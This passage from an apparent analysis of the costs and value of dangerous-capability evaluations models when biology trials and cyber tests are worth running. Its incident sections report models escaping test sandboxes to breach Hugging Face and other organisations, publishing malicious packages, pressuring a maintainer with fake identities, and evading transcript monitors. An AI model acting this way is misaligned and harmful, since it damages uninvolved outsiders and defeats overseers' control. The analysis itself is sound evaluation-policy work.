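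Mougan and colleagues recommend a similar progression, in which evaluators begin with cheap tests and use more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, the tests are saturated or the risk looks higher. The calculation supports this up to the top of the band. Above the band, a sign of higher risk is a reason to act on the risk instead of measuring it again.

### When nearly every model is near the threshold

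A poor battery can leave almost any model near *p\**. The saturated battery described earlier flags nearly every model, and a flag raises a prior of 10% only to 10.4%. By the formula, a run would then be worth 13.3 for each flagged model.

The formula is correct, because the developer knows very little about these models. But models now land near the threshold more because the battery is weak than because of their own capabilities. A rule that reserves expensive runs for models near the threshold would no longer narrow down which models get them, and the developer might save money by writing a better battery. If the prior had been 40%, the same battery would have left flagged models at 41%, well above the band, and the rule would have recommended no runs.

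The proof also doesn't depend on the test being an end-to-end run. The component battery's value peaks at a prior of 10% too, where it is 9.9. Subtracting its cost of 0.5 leaves 9.4, compared with 7.5 for the run, which is a reason to use the battery first. The run differs in its cost, which makes it worthwhile over a narrower range of priors.

### How good the run has to be

A run that returns "capable" equally often for capable and harmless models has no value, even at the action threshold, because *s* − *f* is zero. In the running example, if *s* − *f* is below one third, the run is worth less than its cost of 6 at every prior.

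Some real tests would not meet this standard. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, treated as a yes-or-no test, had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. In the running example, a run with that power and a 5% false-alarm rate would be worth at most 18 × 0.31, or 5.6. The trial had 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise the maximum value to 12.2.

The weaker a test is, the closer the prior must be to *p\** for the test to have any value. De Lara and Gossner (2019) explain why in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. Even a little information can settle the choice for someone who is indifferent between two actions, but if they already prefer one, information has no value unless it could change their choice. In the running example, a test with a 50% detection rate and a 40% false-alarm rate would have value only if the prior were between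 8.2% and 11.8%, even if the test were free. For the end-to-end run, the corresponding range is 0.7% to 34.5%.

The formulas also show which errors are most worth reducing. In Allenbrand's framework, when the developer follows the result, the value of raising the detection rate is proportional to *p*, and the value of lowering the false-alarm rate is proportional to 1 − *p*. The table applies this to the running example.

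| Prior | Value of one more percentage point of detection | Value of one fewer percentage point of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

For a model at 20%, the team should focus on better tools, prompts and token budgets, so that the run misses fewer capable models. For a model at 5%, the team gains more by checking successful runs for cheating and making the target more realistic.

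A poor set-up also narrows the band. If doubts about the set-up lowered the detection rate to 57%, as in the earlier calculation, the band would be 6.8% to 13.5%. A run on the 12% model would still be worthwhile, but its net value would drop from 6.4 to 1.4.

### A range of priors

Team members rarely agree on a single prior. If all their priors are inside the testing band, say from 6% to 20%, the run is worthwhile whoever is right. If all are above the band, or all are below it, nobody has a reason to run the test.

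With a wider range of estimates, a run can be worth its cost at the average estimate even if it isn't at either extreme. Suppose one adviser puts the probability at 4% and another at 35%. The first would release the model with standard safeguards and thinks a run is worth 4.8, less than its cost. The second would install stronger safeguards whatever the run found, so thinks it is worth nothing. Both advise against the run. But a developer that gives their views equal weight has a prior of 19.5%, at which the run is worth 8.3 and has a net value of 2.3.

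Each adviser is confident enough not to need the run, and neither has made a mistake, but the developer doesn't know which of them to believe. It should therefore average their probabilities first and then calculate the run's value. If it averaged the advisers' own valuations instead, it would get 2.4 and wrongly reject the run.

The result depends on the weights. If the developer gave the second adviser's view three quarters of the weight, the prior would be about 27%, just above the band, and the developer should install the safeguards without a run. When the range is this wide, the team should record how it chose the weights, because that choice can determine whether the run goes ahead.

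### More than two actions

Developers often have more than two options. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. The general-use form has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

With several actions there are several break-even points, and the value of a run can change direction or slope at each. In the earlier example with imperfect safeguards, they were at 13%, 33% and 75%. The same end-to-end run now has these values:

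| Prior | Best action without a run | Action after "not capable" | Action after "capable" | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Stronger safeguards | 0.05 |
| 12% | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Restrict access | 13.1 |
| 20% | Stronger safeguards | Standard safeguards | Hold the release | 13.0 |
| 40% | Restrict access | Standard safeguards | Hold the release | 6.3 |
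| 60% | Restrict access | Stronger safeguards | Hold the release | 3.5 |

The run on the 60% model now has some value, because different results lead to different actions, but that value is still less than the run's cost. The testing band extends from about 6% to 40%, with a much higher upper end than before. The value of a run is still highest at the first break-even point, where it reaches 14.7. It starts to fall faster at 33% and has a second, very small peak of 2.8 at 75%.

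More options do not always make a test more valuable. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives the example of a doctor who can put an injured hand in a cast or do nothing. If the doctor is torn between the two, any information helps. Adding a cautious middle option, such as exercises, can make weak information worthless, because the doctor would choose the exercises whatever the information showed. Adding surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of a serious fracture, never makes information less valuable.

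Stronger safeguards can act as a middle option in the same way. If a developer could only release with standard safeguards or hold the model, it would be indifferent between the two at a prior of 22.5%, where the run would be worth 26.2. Adding the stronger but imperfect safeguards as a third option reduces the run's value to 12.4. The value of the weak test, with a 50% detection rate and a 40% false-alarm rate, falls from 3.5 to zero because the developer would choose the stronger safeguards after either result.

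## Counting money and time

The running example puts the cost of the end-to-end run at $6 million: $2 million in money, $3 million for delay and $1 million for hazard. Two million dollars is realistic for a laboratory trial but far too high for a simulated network attack, where one attempt can cost less than a night in a hotel. The delay figure is even cruder, because it is the same however long the run takes.

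### What tests in biology cost

Luca Righetti, writing for METR, estimates that Active Site's trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, a broader set of questions on practical biology research, cost $2.9 million. On these figures, a trial costs about as much as a leading question set. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the difference much higher, with a *benchmark* (a standard set of questions or tasks) costing tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large enough trial costing millions.

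The two sources agree about trials, and $0.4 million is within SecureBio's range for a benchmark, so the disagreement comes from the LAB-Bench figure. Righetti's $2.9 million is probably based on a grant. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,946,250 over two years for FutureHouse, the nonprofit behind LAB-Bench, to create "benchmarks" in the plural. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* (2024) dates the award to March 2024, and LAB-Bench came out that year, so much of the money probably paid for later work.

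Other grants for building benchmarks are also large. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.7 million for the Center for Open Science to test how well models evaluate, replicate and conduct research, and $863,143 for a Princeton benchmark on AI research and development. Grants like these can support a whole research project, while SecureBio seems to be pricing a single benchmark. SecureBio's range is therefore the better guide for a developer that needs one more set of virology questions, while the grants are the better guide for one that wants a team to keep producing new tests.

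The price of a trial also means little without its detection rate. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant, and its trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take between 600 and 700 participants and cost around $8 million at the same price per person. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure would be lower. But in the running example, raising the run's money cost from 2 to 8 would shrink its testing band from 4.8–23.6% to 9.0–12.7%.

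### Building a test, running it again and replacing it

A team deciding whether to run an existing test on another model should ignore what the test cost to build, because that money is already spent. SecureBio says running a benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what it cost to build, though the cost can still be significant if the model does a lot of reasoning.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports what some benchmarks cost to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $500 for each pairing. Running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent. These benchmarks don't measure dangerous capabilities, but a component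 battery that has models use tools over many steps would have similar costs.

Spending more does not guarantee a better measurement. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. For written questions, researchers have cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best comparable reduction is about 3.5-fold. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may not achieve even that, because they need to know whether one model's score exceeds a fixed threshold. A small sample of tasks can rank models correctly while measuring each score poorly.

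A laboratory trial is much harder to repeat. Righetti says that once a team has recruited participants, giving them another AI model is straightforward, which is true of models available during the trial. To test a model released six months later, the team needs more laboratory time and new novices, because the first group has had weeks of practice. Testing two models separately in one trial also means splitting the participants into three groups, including the internet-only group, so a trial with 153 people would have 51 in each.

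Tests also become less useful as models improve. Righetti points out that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, which makes a benchmark's yearly cost closer to that of a trial. SecureBio says benchmarks typically last a few generations of models. They can both be right, because Righetti means how long a benchmark can show that models do worse than experts, while SecureBio means how long it can track differences between models. The Virology Capabilities Test stopped showing that models do worse than experts in early 2025, but it could still separate models in 2026. If the test cost $0.4 million, it cost $0.8 million per year of use if it worked for six months, or about $0.13 million per year if it worked for three years.

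Trial results also go out of date, since they describe the models that participants used. SecureBio suggests keeping them useful for longer by finding benchmark questions that match the points where a model helped or misled people in the laboratory. Evaluators could then put those questions to each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues took a step toward this by checking whether 2026 models still made the mistakes that had misled Active Site's participants. The method assumes that a model that answers those questions better will also help novices more, and a few trials can barely test that assumption.

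### Cheap attempts in cybersecurity

Each extra attempt on a simulated network costs little more than the computing it uses. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 per attempt, and a maximum below $60, for separate hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network, allows 100 million tokens, so at the same prices an attempt that used them all might cost up to $120. Thirty such attempts would cost at most $3,600, about a five-hundredth of the cost of Active Site's trial.

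Cheap attempts still add up when success is rare. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the *expected cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

| Task | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

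Even at a success rate of 1.7%, the expected cost per success on the first task is $224, which many criminals could afford. An evaluator needs a larger budget than the attacker, because it has to be fairly sure of seeing a success if one is possible. For a 95% chance of at least one success, it would need 175 attempts at the first task, costing about $670, and 71 at the second, costing about $2,850. Both totals are about three times the expected cost per success.

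The measure suits attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. Irregular notes that it is less useful for an attack on one well-defended system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close off the route. The measure also changes as prices fall. Cottier (2025) estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Even at the slowest rate, after one year the $965 attack would cost about $107.

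Cottier also says that testing AI capabilities thoroughly costs millions of dollars a year, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." These statements are compatible with $10 attempts, because a full evaluation involves many tasks, each repeated several times. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. But stopping early can understate what models can do, since they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

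Most of the money goes into creating the target. Experts build AISI's networks, and AISI has not published what the networks cost. Tests also take time to prepare. According to *FrontierCyber*, Irregular began work on its test of attacks against real, current software and devices six months before announcing it. A developer that starts such a project only after seeing a worrying model will get the result too late for the release decision.

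Evaluators need harder tests because models master the old ones so quickly. By May 2026, models were scoring near the maximum on AISI's set of shorter tasks, and the Astra models have since nearly exhausted Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows that some tests reach their limit much sooner than others. The model solved all 22 of the medium and hard single tasks at least once and 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, but only 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges. The single tasks could therefore no longer measure improvement in whether a model can solve them at all, while FrontierCyber could still measure large gains.

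Once a suitable network exists, end-to-end runs cost little, so there is less reason to reserve them for models near the action threshold. Suppose that, in the running example, a run takes almost no money or time, leaving only the hazard of 1. The testing band then extends from 1.4% to 32.7%, compared with 9.0% to 12.7% for a laboratory trial costing $8 million. A developer has to choose carefully which models to put through such a trial, but could reasonably run the network attack on most models whose capability is in any real doubt.

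### What happens while the test runs

The loss from delay depends on whether the developer holds the release while waiting for the result, releases the model with stronger safeguards, or releases it with standard ones.

Suppose people will use the model for 26 weeks before a successor replaces it, and that harm, the cost of safeguards and the benefits lost by holding the model all build up evenly over those weeks. The prior is one in nine, or about 11%, so without a test the developer would choose stronger safeguards. By the formula for priors above the threshold, an immediate result from the end-to-end run would be worth 19 − 55/9, or about 12.9.

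If the run takes eight weeks and the developer releases with stronger safeguards in the meantime, the result can save money only in the remaining 18 of the 26 weeks, so it is worth 12.9 × 18/26, or 8.9. If the run takes 20 weeks, only six weeks remain and the result is worth 3.0. Subtracting 2 for the run's monetary cost and 1 for its hazard leaves a net value of 5.9 for the eight-week run and about zero for the 20-week run. The original flat charge of 3 for delay is about right for a six-week run.

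The table compares the three ways of waiting. Each figure is the saving relative to using stronger safeguards for all 26 weeks without testing, before subtracting money and hazard. Holding the model for 26 weeks is a loss of 45, as in the earlier table.

| While the test runs | 8-week run | 20-week run |
|---|---|---|
| Release with stronger safeguards | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Release with standard safeguards | 8.2 | 1.3 |
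| Hold the release | 1.2 | −16.3 |

Holding the model is the most expensive way to wait, because the developer gives up all the benefits of release to avoid a harm that the stronger safeguards would also have prevented. If the developer insists on holding the model, the run is worth its cost only if the result arrives within about seven weeks.

Releasing with standard safeguards is only slightly worse here than releasing with stronger ones, because the prior is just above the action threshold. At a prior of 20%, the expected harm during an eight-week run would be 12.3, compared with 6.2 for the stronger safeguards. At priors below 10%, waiting with standard safeguards is cheaper. While it waits, the developer should generally use whichever option it would have chosen without a test, provided it can still change course afterwards.

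A test that finishes after the developer has published the model's weights has no value for the decision to publish them, so the developer must either wait for the result or decide without it. Righetti recognises this limit but thinks that, for models developers can still control, a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the stakes in those months are not too high.

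The assumption that costs build up evenly also matters. Some safeguards take months of engineering before release, and a company cannot recover that work if a later test result is "not capable". If half of the 20 were spent up front, an eight-week run would be worth 2.9, slightly less than its money and hazard costs, instead of 8.9. Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, partly because recent protections against biological and chemical misuse probably took months to build. This is sensible, but a company that follows the advice has less to gain from a trial that might have shown the safeguards to be unnecessary.

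### Trials and release schedules

Righetti says AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Four new frontier models launched during Active Site's eight-week trial. Active Site gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39-day programme and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The trial therefore tested a changing mix of models, and participants had little time with the newest ones.

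The laboratory work was only part of the delay. According to Righetti, a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. The last session was on 22 August 2025. The team's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is dated 18 February 2026, almost 34 weeks after the first session. That is longer than the model in the example is in use. A developer that received the results privately could have acted sooner.

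Security checks can add to the wait. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a laboratory trial the group was funding, which also compared novices with and without AI. A board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the findings before publication and decide when to release them. The review reduces the risk of publishing something dangerous, but other developers may get the evidence late.

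Righetti considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, a bigger obstacle than money. He expects later trials to take less time now that a team has experience, though some of the delay would remain because cells take time to grow and novices take time to learn. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat such trials perhaps once a year, and not for every model. A trial on that schedule will mostly inform decisions about later models, so its value should include the savings on those decisions, discounted for how much the models have changed.

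### How testing effort affects the time to notice a danger

When developers release one model after another, they also need to know how long a dangerous capability might go unnoticed. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay mathematically. They place AI models on a single scale of danger and assume that a test can miss a danger but never raises a false alarm. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected.

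The *detection rate* in their model differs from *s*. It measures how much effective testing there is at each level of danger. If the rate is a constant *k*, and the most capable model is *d* points beyond the threshold, the probability that nobody has noticed the crossing is

*e*^(−*kd*).

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models become more dangerous by one point per time step. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the expected lag from 1.5 steps to 0.5. Rates of 0.5 and 2 reproduce these figures. At the lower rate, the chance that the tests have not revealed the threshold crossing by the time models reach 10 is *e*^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

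The results are much worse if evaluators test less beyond the threshold. Suppose the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests. An evaluator that started with the lower rate then has about a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether, since *e*^(−0.5 − 0.4) is 0.41. With the higher rate, the chance is about 9%. A test set whose hardest tasks are just beyond the threshold has this weakness, so evaluators need to start building harder tests before models finish the current ones. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the models' current level and tests for more severe dangers.

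In the running example, harm builds up at 200/26, or about 7.7, a week while a capable model is in use with standard safeguards. If each time step is 13 weeks, noticing the danger one step earlier would prevent about 100 in expected harm. If testing continues at a constant rate *k* without an upper limit, the average lag is 1/*k* steps, so raising the rate from 0.5 to 1 saves a full step, but raising it from 1 to 2 saves only half a step.

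These numbers are illustrations, and Bova and colleagues explain that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which makes extra testing look better than it is. The component battery in the running example flags 40% of harmless models, so using it more often would catch some dangers sooner but also make the developer pay for many unnecessary safeguards. The calculation is more useful for comparing ways to spread a testing budget across levels of danger than for deciding how large the budget should be.

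## Counting the harm a test can do

Testing more often also gives a model more chances to do damage. The running example sets the hazard of an end-to-end run at $1 million regardless of the model's capability, and treats the component battery as almost harmless. Neither assumption fits the events of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against real people and organisations.

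### Kinds of hazard

In cybersecurity, the main hazard is damage to computers outside the test. Either design can cause it, because even a single hacking puzzle usually requires the model to run code. An end-to-end run gives each attempt more time and tools, but a battery of component tests contains many more tasks.

Written biology questions involve no dangerous materials, whereas an accident in a laboratory test with a real pathogen could cause the harm evaluators want to prevent. Active Site avoided this risk by having novices produce a harmless virus, but such a trial cannot show whether they could manage steps that only a dangerous virus requires.

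A laboratory trial also trains its participants. Active Site's novices had eight weeks to practise skills that biology students learn routinely, so the hazard was probably small. It would grow if researchers made the tasks more like building a weapon, which would also make the results more informative. The internet-only group gets the same practice, so part of this hazard exists even if the AI is no help.

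Published details can help an attacker too. A report on a laboratory trial may show where novices get stuck, and a question set published with its answers reveals the knowledge it tests. A cybersecurity report may reveal an unfixed weakness. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly for this reason. A developer can act on a result without publishing it, so this harm counts mainly against publishing the result rather than running the test. But secrecy keeps other evaluators from learning from the test, and Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying incident so that others could study it.

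### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, largely to look for answers to the tasks. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage.

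Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The company noticed the activity on 19 July, ten days after the models first entered an outside system, although staff had seen warning signs since late May.

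OpenAI stopped the evaluation and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A spokesperson told Fortune that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) estimated that computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's new monitoring also adds a continuing computing overhead of roughly 20%, since the company now applies it to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

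Even the low estimate for the investigation is eight times the $0.5 million total cost of the component battery in the running example. A battery is safe if the model can only answer questions, but ExploitGym let models run code, and splitting an attack into small tasks did not stop the models from carrying out a much larger attack.

The difficulty of the tasks made the incident worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident. This complicates the advice to build harder tests before models master the current ones. A harder test may contain tasks that today's models can't solve, and a persistent model may then look for a way around them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside evaluators to confirm beforehand that every task can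 be solved in principle.

### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations, all of which it stopped on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which models had broken into a total of three organisations. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

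In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but it now concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Blocking internet access would have prevented these incidents, but it would not make a reckless model safe in the next badly configured test.

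AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs on two simulated networks, with seven models. AISI had left internet access open on purpose, and in ten of the runs a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person responsible for the project. That person refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had considered the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

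In October, Anthropic reported milder cases from its evaluations and internal use. Among other things, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

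### How often tests cause incidents

The reviews give very different rates.

| Runs reviewed | Number of runs | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic looked for break-ins while AISI counted any action outside the test's scope. Many of Anthropic's runs may also have had no working route to the internet. AISI's task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the nine Mythos 5 runs affected real people and organisations.

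Even a very low incident rate matters if there are enough runs. At Anthropic's rate, a model that tried each of 898 tasks once would have about a 4% chance of causing at least one incident. At the rate for Mythos 5, thirty attempts would almost certainly cause one. As the earlier calculations showed, thirty attempts catch many more of the capable models than ten do, but they also carry about three times the hazard.

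The harm a test can do depends on how the model behaves as well as what it can do. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

### Hazard that rises with the probability of capability

Still, a model that cannot break into a company's network cannot do so by accident, so the expected hazard should rise with *p*, the probability that the model is capable. Suppose the run causes an expected harm of 30 if the model is capable and none if it is not. The flat hazard of 1 becomes 30*p*, and the run's total cost changes from 6 to 5 + 30*p*.

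Using the earlier formulas for the value of the run, the net value is now

- 145*p* − 1 − (5 + 30*p*) = 115*p* − 6 below the action threshold of 10%, and
- 19 − 55*p* − (5 + 30*p*) = 14 − 85*p* above it.

These reach zero at 5.2% and 16.5%, so the testing band shrinks from 4.8–23.6% to 5.2–16.5%.

| Prior | Value before costs | Expected hazard | Net value with flat hazard | Net value with rising hazard |
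|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 10% | 13.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 12% | 12.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

Most of the loss is at the upper end, partly because the hazard is greater there. The run is also less useful there, since above the threshold it saves money only by clearing a harmless model. If the model is capable, the run can at best confirm the decision the developer would have made anyway, and it may cause an incident. At a prior of 20%, a "not capable" result would still reverse the decision, but it is no longer likely enough to justify the run.

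The figure of 30 is invented, but the investigation costs at OpenAI suggest that it is not too high. It could represent a one-in-three chance of an incident costing $90 million, including harm to outsiders and the work the developer has to pause. If the expected harm from testing a capable model were above 85, the test would not be worth running, whatever the prior.

A battery of hacking tasks could carry the same hazard. Its cost would then be 0.5 + 30*p*, and its testing band would shrink from 4.7–54.8% to 5.7–22.5%. At a prior of 30%, its net value would fall from 5.2 to −3.8. A battery of written questions would keep the wider band, so the usual assumption that component tests are cheap and safe to start with is much more reliable in biology than in cybersecurity.

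### What containment gains and loses

All three organisations have responded by making their tests safer. Anthropic now wants cyber evaluations to run by default in a hardened environment without internet access, with a monitor that can end a run as soon as the model exceeds its scope. Exceptions depend on whether evaluators can reliably detect and stop such a run. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building controls that allow some connections and block others.

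AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it and the models it tested needed to download tools. A test on a closed network may therefore miss a model that would succeed with internet access, which lowers the detection rate. It may also lower the false-alarm rate, because a model cannot look up published solutions.

Suppose containment adds 1 to the cost of each run and removes nine-tenths of the hazard. The total cost is then 6 + 3*p*. Whether containment is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces detection.

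| Set-up | Net value at a prior of 10% | Testing band |
|---|---|---|
| No containment, detection rate 80% | 5.5 | 5.2% to 16.5% |
| Containment, detection rate 80% | 7.2 | 4.9% to 22.4% |
| Containment, detection rate 70% | 5.4 | 5.6% to 17.1% |

If the contained test catches capable models just as well, containment restores most of the lost value. If it misses an additional ten of every hundred capable models, nearly all the gain disappears. At a prior of 10%, the break-even point is a drop of about nine percentage points in the detection rate.

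Even near that point, a developer has good reason to choose containment. The calculation adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, while a developer that accepts a less informative test knows what it is giving up. A developer that doesn't pay for all the damage to outsiders will also tend to contain its tests too loosely.

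It is uncertain whether containment can remove nine-tenths of the hazard. The Hugging Face incident started in an environment that OpenAI had tested and believed to be isolated. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents, but that monitors reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. These checks replay known incidents, so they probably overstate how well the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

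Evaluators can go further and simulate everything. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole computing environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This method safely shows what a model will try, but it is poor evidence of whether an attack would work on a real server. It may not even predict a model's behavior well outside the simulation. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

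### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

A defender of risky testing can reply that if a model can do such damage, people will discover this either in a test or in use, and a test is the better place. AISI makes a version of this argument when it says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", and the incident led to tighter security at several organisations.

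But evaluators create conditions that ordinary users do not, because they switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do and instruct it to attack something. After the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Most of this damage would probably not have happened without the tests.

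A developer also cannot assume that someone is watching more closely during a test. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the first alert, but the models had been acting outside their scope for three days. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

The reply also risks counting the same benefit twice. OpenAI lists unauthorised actions by the model itself as a danger of advanced cyber capability, alongside misuse by people. If *H* includes both, the calculation already counts the accidents in use that the run would prevent, so the developer should not also subtract them from the hazard of testing. If *H* covers only misuse, the developer should raise it. Suppose accidents in use would do as much harm as accidents in testing, a generous assumption given OpenAI's 100-fold difference. *H* would then rise from 200 to 230, and the testing band would move from 5.2–16.5%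 to 4.3–15.4%. The argument therefore supports testing some models that look safer, but it weakens the case for testing models that already look dangerous, because those would get stronger safeguards anyway.

A better version of the reply is that skipping an evaluation does not remove the hazard of training the model and using it inside the company. OpenAI's models had already gained unauthorised internet access during training in May. Only the extra harm from the test should therefore count against it. If half of the 30 would have occurred in internal work anyway, the run's cost would be 5 + 15*p* and its testing band would widen to 4.6–20%. An outside evaluator such as AISI cannot make the same deduction, because the developer's internal work continues whether or not AISI runs its test.

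## Choosing the order of tests

An evaluator who runs the component battery first can save the end-to-end run for models whose battery result makes it worthwhile. In the running example, this is worth far more than using either test alone. The priors here are probabilities before either test, whereas those in the earlier calculations already took the battery's result into account.

### A battery followed by a run

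Suppose a developer has 2,000 models, each with a 5% prior probability of being capable, so 100 of them are capable. Without a test, the developer would release all 2,000 with standard safeguards, and the expected harm would be 20,000.

The battery flags 95 of the capable models and 760 of the others. A flagged model has an 11% chance of being capable, which is close to the 10% action threshold, where an end-to-end run is most valuable. A cleared model has a 0.4% chance, so the developer releases it with standard safeguards and no further testing. End-to-end runs on the 855 flagged models then return "capable" for 76 capable models and 38 others, and the developer applies stronger safeguards to those 114 models.

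| Plan for 2,000 models | Tests | Safeguards | Harm from missed models | Total | Net value per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | – |
| Battery on every model | 1,000 | 17,100 | 1,000 | 19,100 | 0.45 |
| Run on every model | 12,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 19,500 | 0.25 |
| Battery, then a run if flagged | 6,130 | 2,280 | 4,800 | 13,210 | 3.40 |

The combined plan misses 24 capable models, compared with 20 for the run alone and 5 for the battery alone. It still has the lowest total because it avoids more than half of the runs and most of the safeguards that the battery alone would trigger.

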